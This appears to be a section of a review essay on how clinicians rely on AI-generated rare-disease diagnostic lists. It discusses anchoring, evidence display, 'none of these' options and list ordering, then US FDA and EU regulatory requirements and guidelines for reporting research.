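A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the list forms it without the machine's influence. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this procedure with people reading animal X-rays. They agreed with the AI most when they saw its findings from the start, mainly on findings that mattered less for the animal's care. Those who recorded their own reading first changed it for only 5% of the findings on which the AI disagreed. They seem to have anchored on their own reading instead of the AI's.

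Recording an unaided answer first would suit rare diseases poorly if it protected doctors' right answers but also made them keep wrong ones, because the first idea is usually wrong. However, doctors in the RaDaR trial answered first and still improved by 36 points, so the step doesn't always stop them from changing their minds. It doesn't fully protect right answers either, since the dermatology doctors also answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that wrong advice contradicted.

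In *AI Consilium*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a more elaborate version with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the collaboration didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. The order of the opinions may therefore matter less than whether the clinician gets a second opinion at all.

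### Showing the evidence

Evidence beside each entry should help a doctor catch errors, and in the radiology trial step-by-step reasoning did raise accuracy, by 12.2 points over no advice (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). A single diagnosis without reasoning raised it by 5.0 points, which could be due to chance. But evidence can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. The dermatology doctors judged whether each cited source supported the LLM's answer, and those judgements went with very different behaviour:

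| | A source seemed to support the LLM | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, LLM right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, LLM wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking sources helped when it exposed weak support, but not when a source appeared to back the wrong answer. The researchers didn't randomly assign the sources, so some doctors may have accepted an answer first and then read its sources generously. The numbers in the second row are also small. Even so, the result is a reason for caution with agent systems such as DeepRare, whose references can be accurate articles about a disease the patient doesn't have.

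*AI Consilium* cites an earlier experiment by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't prevent the drop. *DiagLink* (2026), however, reports that doctors trusted its tool's correct diagnoses more than its wrong ones, and its developers credit the display of evidence with reducing anchoring. But they were testing their own system and compared only 36 diagnoses, 19 of them wrong.

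None of these studies isolated the effect of showing the findings *against* each entry, which may be more useful than showing the findings for it. A line such as "polar cataract: not recorded in disease B" would show the boy's doctor a finding that disease B doesn't explain. Phenotype rankers already have the information needed to produce such a line. An LLM can write one too, but the doctor would have to check that it was true.

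### A "none of these" option

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu) came close to testing this safeguard. Twenty doctors at a Japanese university hospital read the same 20 case histories, each with an AI's list of ten diseases. Half the lists didn't include the right disease. Ten of the doctors also had to say, for each case, whether they thought it was on the list.

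Asking doctors whether the list contained the correct disease didn't help them diagnose. Those who had to answer the question diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They judged the list correctly 61.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They diagnosed more accurately when they judged the list correctly, but this may only mean that a doctor who knows the disease can see whether it is listed.

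With ten doctors in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also relied entirely on the doctor to consider "none of these", whereas a tool could add that option itself when the patient's findings match no profile well. The tool would need a reliable signal for this, and the gap between the first two scores isn't one.

A list that omits the right disease isn't always harmful. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* describes a randomised experiment in which participants wrote down alternative diagnoses. They included the correct diagnosis 69% of the time when only prompted to think of alternatives, 66% with a checklist that omitted it and 89% with a checklist that included it. The incomplete checklist didn't help, but it apparently did little harm. It is unknown whether an incomplete list ranked by an AI would affect doctors as little.

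### Unordered lists and marks for treatable diseases

Showing the entries in alphabetical order would keep doctors from favoring a disease because the tool ranked it first, but it would also discard the useful information in the ranking. In the earlier example of ten patients with ten-entry lists, a doctor following the tool's order checked 51 entries to diagnose seven patients. In random order, the right disease would be in position 5.5 on average, and the doctor would check 68 or 69 entries to make the same seven diagnoses.

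Grouping diseases by test may be a better compromise. If one gene panel can confirm or exclude four entries, their order hardly matters, and the page could show them together under the name of the test. A doctor who believed the wrong one would still order the right test. Grouping would not help when the diseases need different tests, and most of the wrong endorsements from Jiang and colleagues' ranker were of diseases with no detectable relation to the right one.

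A separate mark for treatable diseases would give doctors information that a ranking by probability leaves out. Suppose one disease on the list has a 40% chance of being right and no treatment, while a treatable disease in fourth place has a 5% chance and a cheap blood test. Testing 100 such patients for the treatable disease would find about five who could benefit, which may be a good reason to test for it first. But if half the entries carry a mark, doctors may stop noticing it. None of the experiments here tested unordered lists, grouping or these marks with rare-disease lists, so the case for each rests on reasoning.

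### What regulators ask

In the United States, decision-support software for health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must work with ordinary medical information, support a professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA issued its current guidance on these criteria in January 2026, which is final but not legally binding.

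Under the FDA's guidance, a prioritised list of diagnostic options counts as support for a decision, so a program that ranks diseases from a patient's recorded findings could fall outside device regulation if it also met the other criteria. A program that interprets the patient's genetic variants would be regulated as a device, because the FDA treats sequence data, including filtered lists of variants, as patterns. Adding exome data to a tool like DeepRare would make it more accurate but would also bring the exome analysis under device rules. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients or families is also a device.

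Software that gives one specific diagnosis fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Its example is a diagnostic tool that shows one disease when the alternatives are "highly improbable". National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether only one option is appropriate, and DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the FDA can withdraw its leniency for a product or a whole category. Rare-disease tools would seldom have a strong case for showing only one diagnosis, because even among the tenth of patients with the clearest results, the first entry from Jiang and colleagues' ranker was wrong for about three in ten.

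JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA's 2026 revision also removed automation bias and time pressure from the factors that decide whether software merely supports a clinician. The current text discusses both under the fourth criterion instead, because a doctor with little time can't properly review the basis for a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions fails that criterion.

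To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the required inputs, how the program works, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The program should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. A bare list of disease names from an LLM would fall well short of this. But the rule is based on the assumption that doctors who can review the evidence will rely less on the recommendation, and the dermatology study suggests that a plausible source can make them rely on it more.

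European rules have no equivalent exemption for prioritised lists. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including designing them to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

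### What researchers should report

Reporting guidelines set out what a published study should disclose but don't set a standard of accuracy or safety. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) cites two that apply to diagnostic LLMs. DECIDE-AI covers the first small trials of decision-support systems in clinical use. Researchers following it should describe the users, how the system fitted into their work, how they interacted with it, and any errors or harm to patients. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of LLMs more generally, and the details to report include the model's version, its training data's end date and the prompts.

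For a trial of shortlists, these details should include the number and order of the entries the doctor saw, and any scores or evidence shown beside them. Researchers should also report doctors' answers separately for cases in which the right disease was first, lower down, or missing from the list. Otherwise, an overall gain in accuracy could hide losses in the last two groups.
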